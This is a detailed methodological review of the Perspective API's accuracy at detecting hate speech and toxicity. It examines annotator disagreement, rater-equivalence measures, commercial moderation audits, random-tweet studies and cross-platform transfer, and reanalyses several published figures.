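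Annotators still disagree a lot after obviously careless ones are removed. In *Ex Machina*, a Jigsaw and Wikimedia Foundation study of personal attacks on Wikipedia, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) made crowd workers pass a ten-question test and removed those who scored below 70% on test questions. This excluded only about the worst 2%, and alpha among the rest was 0.45.

Annotators can also disagree without misreading a post. The annotators of HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, highlighted the words that justified their label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts on the boundary between "hateful" and "offensive", and found that most pairs of annotators who chose different labels had highlighted largely the same words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones. They labeled the same evidence differently, but that could be because the instructions didn't tell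 them how to separate "hateful" from "offensive".

In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers label Reddit comments in six languages after showing them the preceding conversation. When they reviewed the apparent disagreements, they found that many came from different but defensible readings of the same comment. The annotators had to spell out what each comment implied, which leaves more room for alternative readings than a yes-or-no label.

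### Asking for opinions or applying a rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive annotation, in which annotators report their own opinions, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply one written definition whether or not they agree with it.

They tested the difference on 200 tweets from the Davidson dataset. Sixty crowd workers in the UK, randomly divided into three groups of 20, labelled all the tweets as hateful or not.

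| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed written criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Giving annotators the one-sentence definition produced no more agreement than asking for their opinions. Many studies that compare human labels with Perspective's scores give annotators a similarly short definition, as Saveski and colleagues did with Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. The resulting labels are probably closer to opinions than to applications of a rule, even if the paper prints a definition.

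On each of the 200 tweets, the three original annotators had split two to one, so agreement on ordinary tweets would probably be higher in every group. The original majority had called exactly half of the tweets hateful. The agreement figures imply that the group with detailed criteria gave one of the two labels about 83% of the time. Its verdicts must therefore have differed from the original majority's on roughly a third of the tweets or more, so a scorer that matched one set of labels perfectly would have looked mediocre against the other.

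*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) cites research on German hate speech as evidence that low agreement among annotators is common even with detailed guidelines. In Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021), Gordon objects that more precise definitions may lead people to suppress their real views to give the "right" answer. Suppressing personal views is a problem in a study of what readers find hateful, but it is intended in a study of how often posts break a written policy.

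"Accuracy" means different things for opinion-based and rule-based labels. With opinion-based labels, it measures how many people agree with the scorer. If 40% of people find a post hateful, flagging it matches their opinion and leaving it alone matches that of the other 60%, and more annotation won't produce a correct answer. With rule-based labels, accuracy measures how well the scorer applies the rule. The post either meets the definition or doesn't, so annotators who disagree may be wrong.

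Perspective's training labels fall somewhere in between. They record the share of raters who chose a label, as a survey of opinions would, but those raters had first practised on examples with "correct" answers.

Many hate speech datasets don't keep the information needed to tell these cases apart. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of such datasets, found that most merge the annotations into a single label, and that 78, more than half, don't describe their annotators' demographics. Nine discard the texts on which annotators disagreed, which makes any scorer look better than it would on the full collection. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) recommends that when annotators apply a rule, they record which guideline each label is based on. A researcher could then check whether Perspective's misses come from one clause, such as one on stereotypes.

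### A survey of 17,280 people

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues carried out the largest of these studies, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, to find out who considers which comments toxic. They collected 549,058 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan between December 2019 and August 2020, and had people rate 107,620 of them. Of these, 67% came from Twitter, 18% from 4chan and 15% from Reddit. They used Perspective scores to choose the comments and took more from the middle and upper bands, where raters in a pilot had disagreed most.

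The participants were 17,280 crowd workers in the United States, 71% of them white and 16% LGBTQ+. They rated comments in sets of 20 on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", without seeing the surrounding conversation. Five people rated each comment. The survey asked about "toxic" comments because people in another pilot had understood "hateful" more narrowly, so its results are about toxicity.

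All five raters gave the same rating to only 15% of comments. The five-point scale accounts for some of this disagreement, since "slightly toxic" and "moderately toxic" count as different ratings. The raters agreed even less about why a comment was toxic. Of the comments that all five found toxic, only 0.4% received the same reasons (such as insult, threat or identity attack) from everyone. Hate speech annotation depends on this kind of judgement, because an annotator has to decide whether a comment attacks someone's identity or is merely rude.

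Kumar and colleagues then estimated how each characteristic of a participant's background affected their odds of rating a random comment at least "moderately toxic", holding the others constant.

| Participant | Compared with | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Had been a target of toxic content | Had not | 1.48 |
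| Advanced degree | High school | 1.37 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Non-minority | 1.13 |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 (not significant) |
| Had witnessed toxic content | Had not | 0.78 |

Reading the odds ratios as percentages exaggerates these differences. If someone for whom religion is unimportant rates 25% of comments toxic, multiplying the odds by 1.84 raises that share to 38%. The paper reports no significant gender difference, although its appendix gives slightly lower odds for women (0.95) with a p-value of 0.001. Participants answered the questions about being a target or a witness after rating the comments, so the ratings may have influenced those answers.

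For the comparison with Perspective, a comment counted as toxic if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic". By this standard, 2% of comments scoring below 0.1 were toxic, compared with 24% of those between 0.6 and 0.7, 37% of those between 0.8 and 0.9, and 51% of those above 0.9. The share of toxic comments rose with the score, but even the top figure is far below what Jigsaw's "nine in ten people" would suggest. The standard was fairly strict, however, since a comment that all five raters found "slightly toxic" counted as not toxic.

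Kumar and colleagues also read the 200 comments with the largest gaps between Perspective's score and participants' ratings, 100 in each direction. Where Perspective scored too high, 82% of the comments contained profanity that participants did not mind. "Holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83, though every rater found it not at all toxic. Where Perspective scored too low, 39% were identity attacks on minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people, 17% were political messages, 11% were adult content and 9% were threats. These are the most extreme disagreements, so the percentages don't describe Perspective's errors in general. They still point to a problem for measuring hate speech, because identity attacks were the largest group of comments that Perspective scored too low.

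The paper's best-known result is that giving each participant their own threshold improved Perspective's accuracy by 86% on average. The best single threshold for everyone had an accuracy of 0.37, and personal thresholds raised the average to 0.68. Accuracy here means how well Perspective identified the comments a participant wanted removed from view, not the ones they called toxic.

This gain is much less impressive than it sounds. Only 35% of the flags at the shared threshold were correct, so flagging nothing would have been more accurate. The shared threshold did so badly because Kumar and colleagues chose it to maximise F1, then judged it on accuracy. They also tested each personal threshold on the same few ratings they had used to set it. Participants who wanted nothing removed got a threshold of 1.0, which automatically gave them near-perfect accuracy. For 21.6% of participants, the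 best threshold was zero, which flags everything. Thresholds for demographic groups, which are harder to overfit, improved accuracy by at most 20.6% (for age groups) and lowered it slightly for racial groups. Although the survey is good evidence that people differ, it gives little reason to think a personal threshold would work on comments the person has not yet rated.

### Accuracy after allowing for disagreement

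Gordon and colleagues judged classifiers against each annotator's "primary label", the answer that person would give most often if asked repeatedly. They did this to find out how many people would agree with a classifier's decisions, leaving aside slips and changes of mind.

Suppose a person departs from their primary label with probability *p*. Two answers to the same question will then differ with probability

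*r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2.

Raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time on comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic. This gives a *p*, the chance that a rating differs from the rater's underlying view, of about 0.176. Correcting a 60–40 vote for that much noise changes it to about 65–35, since (0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176) ≈ 0.65. So when the vote on a comment is close, raters' inconsistency explains only a little of the disagreement.

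The procedure estimates such a split for every comment, draws ten labels from it, and compares the classifier's output with each label instead of with the majority. Gordon and colleagues summarise the result as a fall in AUC from 0.95, the best published result on the Jigsaw data, to 0.73, the score of a hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority vote. The AUC of a real model, built to a popular design from Jigsaw's public competition, fell from 0.973 to 0.726. Gordon and colleagues did not test Perspective itself.

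Stanford HAI described the real score as "at most .73", but a scorer like Perspective could exceed that. The imaginary classifier gives only yes-or-no answers, so it treats a comment that 40% of people find toxic the same as one that nobody does. For example, if four comments are called toxic by 0, 4, 6 and 10 out of ten people, a classifier that outputs the majority verdict has an AUC of 0.80 against the 40 individual labels. One that outputs the shares 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 has an AUC of 0.90, because it also ranks the two comments within each verdict.

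The size of the correction is uncertain too. The imaginary classifier's AUC is 0.70 with no correction for annotators' inconsistency, and 0.81 with a second method of estimating that inconsistency. Gordon and colleagues checked their main method on 577 comments that some annotators had labelled at least three times. The method moved the AUC only about a third of the way towards the value for the annotators' most frequent answers, which suggests it doesn't remove all the noise.

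Recall falls regardless of the ranking, because even a classifier that predicted every majority vote correctly would match only 49% of the individual "toxic" labels. The rest come from annotators whom the majority outvoted. If the people a comment targets are a small minority of annotators, a scorer can match every majority label and still miss what they object to.

### How many raters a scorer is worth

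Annotators do not always agree, so a scorer's agreement with them is easier to interpret when compared with how well people do on the same task. Wulczyn and colleagues made this comparison for a personal-attack classifier, an early relative of Perspective. They collected 20 labels for each of 8,000 Wikipedia comments. For each comment, they treated ten randomly chosen labels as the truth and compared how well the classifier and a human panel predicted it. The panel's prediction was the average of between one and ten of the remaining labels.

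| Predictor | AUC | Rank correlation with the share who saw an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 worker | 0.885 | 0.54 |
| 3 workers | 0.955 | 0.65 |
| 5 workers | 0.971 | 0.68 |
| 10 workers | 0.985 | 0.71 |
| Classifier | 0.972 | 0.66 |

The classifier beat three workers on both measures, though Wulczyn and colleagues describe it as equal to three. By AUC alone, it matched five. Its individual flags were still not very reliable, since precision and recall were both 63% at the threshold where they are equal on a random sample of Wikipedia comments.

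Resnick and colleagues turned the idea into a general measure, rater equivalence, in a paper first called *Survey Equivalence*. A classifier's rater equivalence is the size of the smallest human panel that would score as well as the classifier. They compare the panel and the classifier with one randomly chosen rater at a time and average the results, because a majority vote hides how divided people were. If 60% of people find a comment toxic, a classifier that flags it will match a randomly chosen rater 60% of the time, but it would look 100% correct against the majority vote of a very large panel.

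Suppose that for half the comments in a collection, 80% of people would call each one hateful, and for the other half, 20% would. Two randomly chosen people agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the comments. The majority of three people matches the more common opinion 89.6% of the time, so it agrees with a new person on 0.896 × 0.8 + 0.104 × 0.2, or 73.8%. For five people, the figure is 76.5%, and no panel can exceed 80%, whatever its size. A scorer that agrees with a random person on 75% of comments therefore does better than one person or the majority of three, but worse than the majority of five.

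A fair comparison between the classifier and the human annotators must measure both against the same human judgments. In Saveski and colleagues' Twitter validation, Perspective agreed better with the workers' majority label (a kappa of roughly 0.5) than the workers did with one another (an alpha of 0.32). That doesn't show that Perspective was better than a worker, because the majority label of three workers is more stable than a single worker's label.

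For the Wikipedia classifier, Resnick and colleagues found a rater equivalence of 4.24, or 7.63 after they recalibrated its scores to match the shares of raters who saw an attack. They measured error with cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong predictions, so recalibration helped considerably even though it hardly changed the AUC. The confidence intervals are wide because each rater beyond the first few improves the panel only slightly.

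Resnick and colleagues do not recommend this approach for every kind of label. They show that when a written rule settles whether each post is hateful, and all mistakes matter equally, no panel size guarantees the right score for a classifier or even the right ranking of two classifiers. They advise obtaining the true labels for at least a sample, which for hate speech would presumably mean having experts on the rule check some of the posts.

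Rater equivalence also depends on who the raters are. Wulczyn and colleagues knew little about their 4,053 workers and warned that Wikipedia's own community might define a personal attack differently. A panel drawn from the groups that hate speech targets could give a very different figure. A researcher can calculate that figure only if the dataset keeps each annotator's labels and records who the annotators are.

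## How accurate Perspective is on hate speech datasets and on ordinary posts

On test sets where about half the texts are hateful, Perspective's accuracy ranges from 60% to nearly 90%, depending on the dataset. In random samples of tweets, where hate speech is rare, most of the tweets it flags are not hate speech.

The first set of figures comes from *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services. The second comes from *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of tweets from a single day. The two sets are not directly comparable because the studies differ in their samples, their measures and the Perspective attribute they used.

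### Four balanced datasets

Hartmann and colleagues sent the five services more than five million queries in 2024. They ran the accuracy tests in spring, repeated them in early summer and got consistent results. All the texts were in English.

The four datasets contain different kinds of hate speech. Civil Comments has reader comments averaging 48 words, and HateXplain has shorter posts, mostly with explicit abuse. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on posts that imply a stereotype. ToxiGen consists largely of machine-generated implicit hate speech, which expresses hatred without slurs or open abuse. One example from ToxiGen is the statement that the amount of melanin in a person's skin is directly correlated with their worth.

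Each service returns several scores for a text. The audit used the highest of those that seemed to match a dataset's labels, so its Perspective results are not for Toxicity or Identity Attack alone. Its word-attribution experiment used a threshold of 0.5, and the error rates below presumably use the same one. The miss rate is the share of hateful texts that Perspective did not flag.

| Dataset | Accuracy | False positive rate | Miss rate | AUC |
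|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 87.8% | 3.3% | 20.9% | 0.972 |
| HateXplain | 70.6% | 42.3% | 20.6% | 0.751 (corrected) |
| SBIC | 60.1% | 21.8% | 55.0% | 0.739 |
| ToxiGen | 61.6% | 1.2% | 75.4% | 0.829 |

The audit's table lists an AUC of 70.2% and an F1 of 75.1% for HateXplain, but the two figures are probably swapped. The error rates imply an F1 of 70.2% if it is an average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts, weighted by their share of the data, and the F1 figures in Perspective's other rows fit the same kind of average. This average can overstate how well Perspective detects hate speech. For ToxiGen it is 55.5%, while the F1 for hateful sentences alone is only about 39%. The HateXplain figures also imply that about 59% of the posts were hateful, although the paper describes the dataset as balanced.

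Perspective scores best on Civil Comments, but this result is the least informative because the dataset is Jigsaw's own and Perspective's training data included such comments. The AUC of 0.972 is in line with the 0.97 to 0.99 that Jigsaw reports for its held-out test data. The audit also kept only the Civil Comments and ToxiGen texts on which all annotators agreed, which removed the hard cases. Similar filtering raised Perspective's AUC in Saveski and colleagues' Twitter validation, so filtering may account for part of the good result here.

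Perspective made opposite errors on HateXplain and ToxiGen. It missed about a fifth of the hateful HateXplain posts, the same as on Civil Comments, but flagged 42% of the harmless ones. On ToxiGen, it flagged almost no harmless sentences but missed three quarters of the hateful ones. Perspective responds to abusive wording, which is common in harmless HateXplain posts and rare in hateful ToxiGen sentences, so these results don't show that it is too strict or too lenient overall.

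### Errors from the threshold and errors from the ranking

Perspective ranks ToxiGen sentences much better than its miss rate of 75% suggests. A hateful sentence scored higher than a harmless one in 83% of pairs (an AUC of 0.829), but many hateful sentences that scored above the harmless ones were still below the threshold. If the scores of hateful and harmless sentences follow two bell curves of equal width, that AUC would allow an accuracy of about 75% at the best threshold, compared with 61.6% in the audit. On SBIC, the same calculation gives only about 67%, because Perspective ranks those posts less well. A lower threshold would therefore help a researcher looking for implicit hate speech, but how much it helps depends on the material.

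The choice of threshold also affects comparisons with the other services.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 92.2% | 70.2% | 80.1% | 70.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 78.6% | 78.0% | 67.4% | 70.3% |
| Perspective | 87.8% | 70.6% | 60.1% | 61.6% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 75.8% | 69.0% | 62.7% | 59.8% |
| Google Natural Language | 69.9% | 66.4% | 64.4% | 62.7% |

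Amazon's accuracy on Civil Comments is more than four percentage points above Perspective's, but their AUCs are almost identical (0.974 and 0.972). Amazon's service flagged more comments, so it missed 8.1% of the toxic ones and wrongly flagged 7.5% of the non-toxic ones. In *Watching the Watchers*, an earlier workshop paper from the same project, Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer suspected that Amazon had trained on this dataset too.

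Perspective ranks last on SBIC by accuracy but second by AUC, behind OpenAI. Its second place is uncertain because Amazon's published AUC of 0.727 looks too low. At the threshold used, Amazon's service flagged 74.9% of the hateful posts and 12.9% of the harmless ones, which would normally mean an AUC of at least 0.81.

OpenAI's error rates on ToxiGen contain another mistake. The audit gives a false positive rate of 5.6% and a miss rate of 33.2%, which would mean an accuracy of about 81% on a balanced dataset, but the same row lists 70.3%. The workshop paper gives a false positive rate of 33.2% and a miss rate of 56.0%, which don't match the reported accuracy either. A false positive rate of 3.3% and a miss rate of 56% reproduce both the accuracy and the F1, so someone probably misplaced a decimal point. If so, OpenAI's service missed more than half of the implicit hate speech, rather than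 the third reported in the audit, but it still did better than Perspective.

Google's Natural Language service, a separate product from Perspective, is at the other extreme. It missed only 1.8% of the toxic Civil Comments but flagged 58.4% of the harmless ones. Of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385.

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) also found that seven systems, including Perspective and several large language models, often gave the same sentence very different scores. It tested them on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences, and the gaps were especially wide for some of the 125 groups the sentences mentioned. Results therefore depend on the choice of system, but determining which system is right requires human labels.

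### Results by target group

Hartmann and colleagues calculated a separate pinned AUC for each of eight groups, using texts about the group and an equal number of texts drawn at random from the whole dataset. Perspective's results were as follows.

| Group | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Black people | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Disabled people | 0.95 | – | 0.82 |
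| Women | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Jewish people | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Latino people | 0.98 | – | 0.72 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Muslims | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

No single group has the lowest AUC on every dataset. Texts about Latino people have the highest AUC on Civil Comments and the lowest on ToxiGen, though the Civil Comments figure is based on only 130 comments. Perspective ranked texts about women fairly well on all three datasets. It was weak on ToxiGen's sentences about Latino and LGBTQIA+ people, but those sentences can be ranked more accurately, since OpenAI's service reached an AUC of 0.86 for both groups.

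A low pinned AUC doesn't show whether harmless texts score too high or hateful ones score too low. Pinned AUC can also fall just because a dataset contains more borderline texts about one group than about another. The audit therefore added an experiment that changes only the word for the group.

### Changing one word

The word-substitution experiment used 34 pairs of terms, such as "Muslim" and "Christian" or "gay" and "straight". The researchers put each term of a pair into the same sentence and subtracted one score from the other. They made 25,738 pairs of sentences from short templates and another 9,190 from HateXplain posts. The template sentence "Being Muslim is fun", for example, scored 0.42 on average across the services, and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36.

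All five services gave higher scores to sentences with LGBTQIA+ terms than to the same sentences with "straight" or "heterosexual". The word "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader label. Differences were larger in harmless sentences, because an abusive sentence already scores near the top whatever group it names. Words for Latino people usually lowered the score, and on the HateXplain posts Perspective was among the services that gave lower scores for both Latino and Asian terms.

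These results are more convincing for the templates than for the real posts. Annotators had labelled 85% of the HateXplain posts in this experiment as hateful, and changing the group can change what a hateful post means. For example, one post claims that Jews run the government, a well-known antisemitic idea, and the altered version makes the same claim about Christians. A fair scorer could give the original a higher score. Some pairs also differ in more than the group. The counterpart of "latino" was "white man", so part of the difference in scores could come from the extra word or from how a service scores the word "white".

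### Which words push the score up or down

Another experiment used SHAP to estimate how much each word contributed to a wrong decision. SHAP hides different combinations of words and averages each word's effect on the score. On HateXplain, the words that contributed most to Perspective's false alarms were "gay", "fucked", "loser", "coward" and "balls". On ToxiGen, they included "terrorist", "queer" and "black", while words such as "lucky", "protect" and "greatest" contributed to Perspective missing hateful sentences.

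The ToxiGen list of false alarms deserves little weight. Perspective wrongly flagged only about 47 of roughly 3,900 harmless sentences (1.2%), and the fifth word on the list is "are". The researchers also ran SHAP only on misclassified texts. The same words may have contributed to many correct decisions, so the lists do not show that Perspective would be more accurate if it ignored them.

Two of the researchers then read a sample of the errors and used the SHAP values to help assign each one a likely cause. When they coded the same texts independently, their agreement was moderate to substantial (kappa about 0.6).

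- In 23% of Perspective's false alarms, the cause was a slur or similar word in a text that was not hateful. Another 16% described a hateful subject without endorsing it, and 9% were counter-speech, meaning speech that opposes hate speech.
- Neutral mentions of a group caused only 6% of Perspective's false alarms, compared with 15% to 27% for the other services.
- Implicit hate speech made up 24% of Perspective's misses, and in 20% a hateful text looked like a neutral description. Unfamiliar names for a group and positive words accounted for 8% each.

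The audit's main conclusion, that moderation services rely heavily on words that name groups, therefore applies less to Perspective than to its competitors. Jigsaw added harmless texts containing such words to Perspective's training data, which may have reduced its reliance on them.

Some of Perspective's apparent errors were probably labeling errors in the datasets. The two readers thought that 13% of its supposed false alarms were hateful and that 11% of its supposed misses were not. They could not decide on another 11% of the false alarms and 12% of the misses. Even with perfect labels, Perspective would have missed a large share of ToxiGen's hate speech.

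### A random sample of tweets

Tonneau and colleagues tested detection models, including Perspective, on ordinary posts. They drew 240,000 tweets at random from all those posted on 21 September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three trained annotators labelled each tweet. For Perspective, they used the Identity Attack attribute.

For English, Perspective's average precision was 95.1% on constructed test sentences, 58.9% on academic hate speech datasets and 10.1% on random tweets. The paper's appendix gives 52.9% for the academic datasets, but with either figure, precision is much lower on those datasets than on the test sentences, and much lower again on the tweets.

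Perspective still did better than most of the open models in the comparison. The language models among them were small ones from 2024, so the result does not show how Perspective compares with current large models.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 540,000 tweets from the same day, collected ten minutes after posting. A fifth of the hateful tweets had disappeared five months later, so collecting tweets at that point would have missed them. The annotators were all native speakers and applied Twitter's policy on hateful conduct. On average across the eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

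Split equally, *HateDay*'s 240,000 tweets give each language or country 20,000, of which only about 58 would be hateful at that rate. An average precision calculated from so few hateful tweets is a rough estimate, so small differences between models or countries may be due to chance.

### How much of the fall is arithmetic

Average precision can fall more than one might expect just because hateful texts become rarer. For example, suppose a scorer has an AUC of 0.91 and its scores again follow two bell curves of equal width.

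| Share of texts that are hateful | Average precision of the same scorer |
|---|---|
| 67% | 95% |
| 8% | 59% |
| 0.29% | 11% |

These values are very close to Perspective's three results. The shares are also plausible, since a little over two thirds of the sentences in HateCheck, the best-known set of constructed English tests, are hateful, as are 5.8% of the Davidson tweets. But the 8% is just the share that reproduces 58.9%, and real scores may not follow bell curves. The calculation shows that a lower share of hateful posts could by itself produce a fall from 95% to 10%, but not that Perspective's ranking stayed equally good.

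Comparing results at similar false positive rates removes the effect of how rare hate speech is. On Civil Comments, Perspective caught 79% of hateful comments while flagging 3.3% of harmless ones. In the follow-up study, the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores included only about half of the hateful tweets, averaged over languages. Nearly all tweets are harmless, so flagging that 3.2% would give a false positive rate of about 3.2%, close to the rate on Civil Comments. This suggests that Perspective ranked the tweets less accurately, although other differences between the tests, including language and attribute, also affect the comparison.

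The 3.2% cutoff also shows the practical problem better than average precision does. About 290 of every 100,000 tweets are hateful. Flagging the 3,200 highest-scoring tweets would catch about 145 of the hateful ones, so fewer than one in twenty flags would be correct.

### Why harmless tweets score high

Offensive tweets that attack no protected group are the main source of false alarms. In the follow-up study, they made up 38% of the tweets in the top 0.5% of scores. Identity Attack should give such tweets low scores, but many ranked above hateful ones. Offensive tweets are much more common than hate speech on Twitter, so mistaking even a small share of them for hate speech produces many false alarms. A dataset with few merely offensive posts would hide this weakness.

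Tweets that quote or mention hate speech caused further false alarms, as did tweets whose meaning depended on context or unusual spelling.

Tonneau and colleagues also found that the groups academic datasets concentrate on are not the ones that tweets attacked most often. A model can score well on a dataset about one group and miss attacks on another. This is plausible for Perspective, whose AUC on ToxiGen in the audit was 0.90 for women and 0.72 for Latino people. Still, the mismatch is probably a smaller problem for Perspective than for a model trained on the academic datasets. Perspective was trained mainly on general online comments, so the mismatch affects how well the datasets predict its performance more than it affects its training.

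### Differences between languages and countries

The amount of hate speech and the groups it targeted varied considerably between the languages and countries in *HateDay*, so an English-language average is a poor guide to any particular English-speaking country. Country samples are also limited because Twitter users choose whether to state a location, and only about a quarter of profiles had a usable one. The follow-up study therefore treats its country results as a secondary check.

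Detection was worst in non-European languages. In the follow-up study, several other European languages had better results than English, although English has far more training data. Identity Attack was the best of the supervised models in every language, so researchers could not have improved detection by switching to one of the open alternatives tested.

The follow-up also tested GPT-5.1, a much larger language model than those in *HateDay*, without giving it any labelled examples. GPT-5.1 found a large share of the hateful tweets, but with very low precision. Unlike Perspective, it gave each tweet a label instead of a score, so there was no threshold to raise to reduce false alarms.

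### What human reviewers would have to do

Tonneau and colleagues concluded in *HateDay* that public models, including Perspective, are unsuited to removing hate speech automatically, and that high moderation rates require substantial human review. The follow-up estimated how much review was needed by simulating moderators who read tweets in order of priority, based on each tweet's predicted hatefulness and its engagement in the first ten minutes.

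With the number of moderators Twitter reported, this system would have prevented about a quarter of users' exposure to hate speech, averaged over the six languages with staffing figures. German needed about 1,000 moderators for a large reduction, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a comparable one. The difference comes from the number of tweets and how well the scores ranked them.

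Preventing 80% of exposure to English-language hate speech would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue, and doing so across all eight languages would have cost 7.9%. The follow-up calls this affordable because the maximum fine under the UK's Online Safety Act is 10% of revenue, though the difference between 7.9% and 10% was not statistically significant. The estimates assume a wage of 20 dollars an hour, adjusted for local purchasing power, and a slower review process than platforms probably use. They also use engagement to measure how many people saw a tweet.

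Moderators can do fairly well with such a poor classifier because they reject the false alarms themselves and can ignore tweets that hardly anyone sees. A researcher measuring how much hate speech there is has to count those tweets too. Reading the top 3.2% would remove the false alarms but leave half of the hateful tweets uncounted in the other 96.8%.

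## How accuracy changes between platforms

Perspective was trained mainly on Wikipedia discussions and news comments. Researchers have used it on tweets, Reddit threads, Mastodon posts and transcripts of TikTok videos, where its scores can be less accurate. In most of the published failures, however, the researchers also asked annotators about something other than toxicity or did not report the threshold they used, so the platform is only one possible cause.

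### Why a new platform can change the ranking

Communities differ in what they accept. On Mastodon, for example, independently run servers set their own rules. *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (2025), which proposes a moderation system for such servers, warns that Perspective's few fixed attributes may not match those rules. Weber and colleagues add that Perspective does not consider national law, which matters if annotators label what is illegal in Germany.

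Perspective's scores can still rank comments correctly on a platform with different norms. If a forum's members tolerate more rudeness than newspaper readers do, a higher threshold may be enough. But if they tolerate swearing and object to polite remarks about someone's origin, no threshold will flag the remarks without also flagging the swearing, which scores higher.

Platforms also differ in post length and vocabulary. In a short post, one swear word can dominate the score. When a community uses a word in a special sense, the model still scores it by its meaning in the training data. Hartmann and colleagues point out that slurs and coded terms keep changing, so accuracy measured on a platform a few years ago may no longer hold there.

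Perspective also scores each post without the conversation around it, which probably matters more on some platforms than on others. A comment under a news article often makes sense alone, but a reply such as "then go back there" depends on the post it answers. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* (Madhyastha, Founta and Specia, 2023) found that people judged more posts toxic when they could see the conversation. If annotators see the thread, some of their disagreement with Perspective will come from context it wasn't given.

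Moderation also affects which comments remain on a platform. Ofcom's *Evaluation in Online Safety* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK communications regulator, summarises research reporting that Facebook automatically hides or removes comments that score above certain thresholds on its own system. The hate speech that remains on a moderated platform is therefore likely to be the kind that is hard to detect automatically.

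Moderation can lower Perspective's recall on a platform without changing any post's score. Suppose a platform has 600 openly hateful posts and 400 veiled ones, and Perspective flags 90% of the open posts and 20% of the veiled ones, for an overall recall of 62%. If moderators then delete 480 of the open posts and none of the veiled ones, recall on the remaining posts falls to about 36%.

### News comments, YouTube and Twitter

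Muralikumar, Yang and McDonald published a direct test of the Perspective API in 2023, using 300 comments, 100 each from news websites, YouTube and Twitter. All the comments concerned the news, since those from YouTube and Twitter were replies to official news channels. Muralikumar's doctoral dissertation, *From Research to UX Practice* (2025), describes the method and results.

Crowd workers rated each comment for toxicity, formality, respectfulness and the presence of stereotypes. The ratings were on an ordered scale, so the analysis used ordinal regression, which estimates the probability of each answer without assuming that the step from "not toxic" to "toxic" is the same size as the step from "toxic" to "strongly toxic".

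The probability that a person would call a comment toxic rose with Perspective's score, and at high scores the two agreed well on all three platforms. Agreement was weaker lower down:

- Above 0.4, the probability of a toxic rating was already at least 50%, so a threshold of 0.7 would miss many comments that people find toxic.
- Below 0.3, the probability that a person would rate a comment "not toxic" was only 30% to 40%. Some of the other ratings were presumably intermediate ones, but a low score was not good evidence that a comment was harmless.

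Raters in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* were much more tolerant of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan than raters in the other study were of comments with similar Perspective scores. The two studies used different scales and standards, so this difference does not measure how the platforms differ.

The 2023 article called its results weak evidence that Perspective transfers between platforms, while the dissertation says that it transfers well. The article's wording seems closer to the evidence. With 100 comments per platform, a simple comparison of two platforms could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points in the share that people call toxic. The regression also had only one term for the score and one for the platform, so it can detect whether people judge YouTube comments more harshly than tweets with the same score. It would need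 another term, for the combination of score and platform, to detect whether the score separates toxic comments from harmless ones less well on YouTube.

Holding the subject constant makes the comparison fairer, but the comments come from news discussion, which is close to what Perspective was trained on. The study therefore gives some reason to trust high toxicity scores on replies to a broadcaster's tweets, but much less reason to trust them in a gaming forum.

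Muralikumar also found that people were more likely to rate comments with higher toxicity scores as informal, disrespectful and stereotypical. Formality and stereotypes are not part of Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. A second regression estimated how human toxicity ratings depended on these three qualities. Changing a comment from respectful to disrespectful raised the probability of a toxic rating by 75 percentage points, and changing it from no stereotype to a heavy one raised it by about 30. Changing it from very informal to very formal made no difference.

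Disrespectful comments may also tend to be informal, and the regression on Perspective's scores did not control for disrespect, so the analysis doesn't establish that informality itself raises Perspective's scores but not people's toxicity ratings. The finding about stereotypes is more useful for hate speech research. People were more likely to call a comment toxic if it contained stereotypes, even after controlling for disrespect, so toxicity labels from human raters may include some of what hate speech annotators look for.

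### Ofcom's 13% and the missing threshold

Ofcom compared Perspective with a model trained on HateXplain, a dataset of Twitter and Gab posts. It tested both on HateXplain posts that were not in the specialised model's training data.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 79% | 13% | 0.23 |
| HateXplain model | 78% | 78% | 0.78 |

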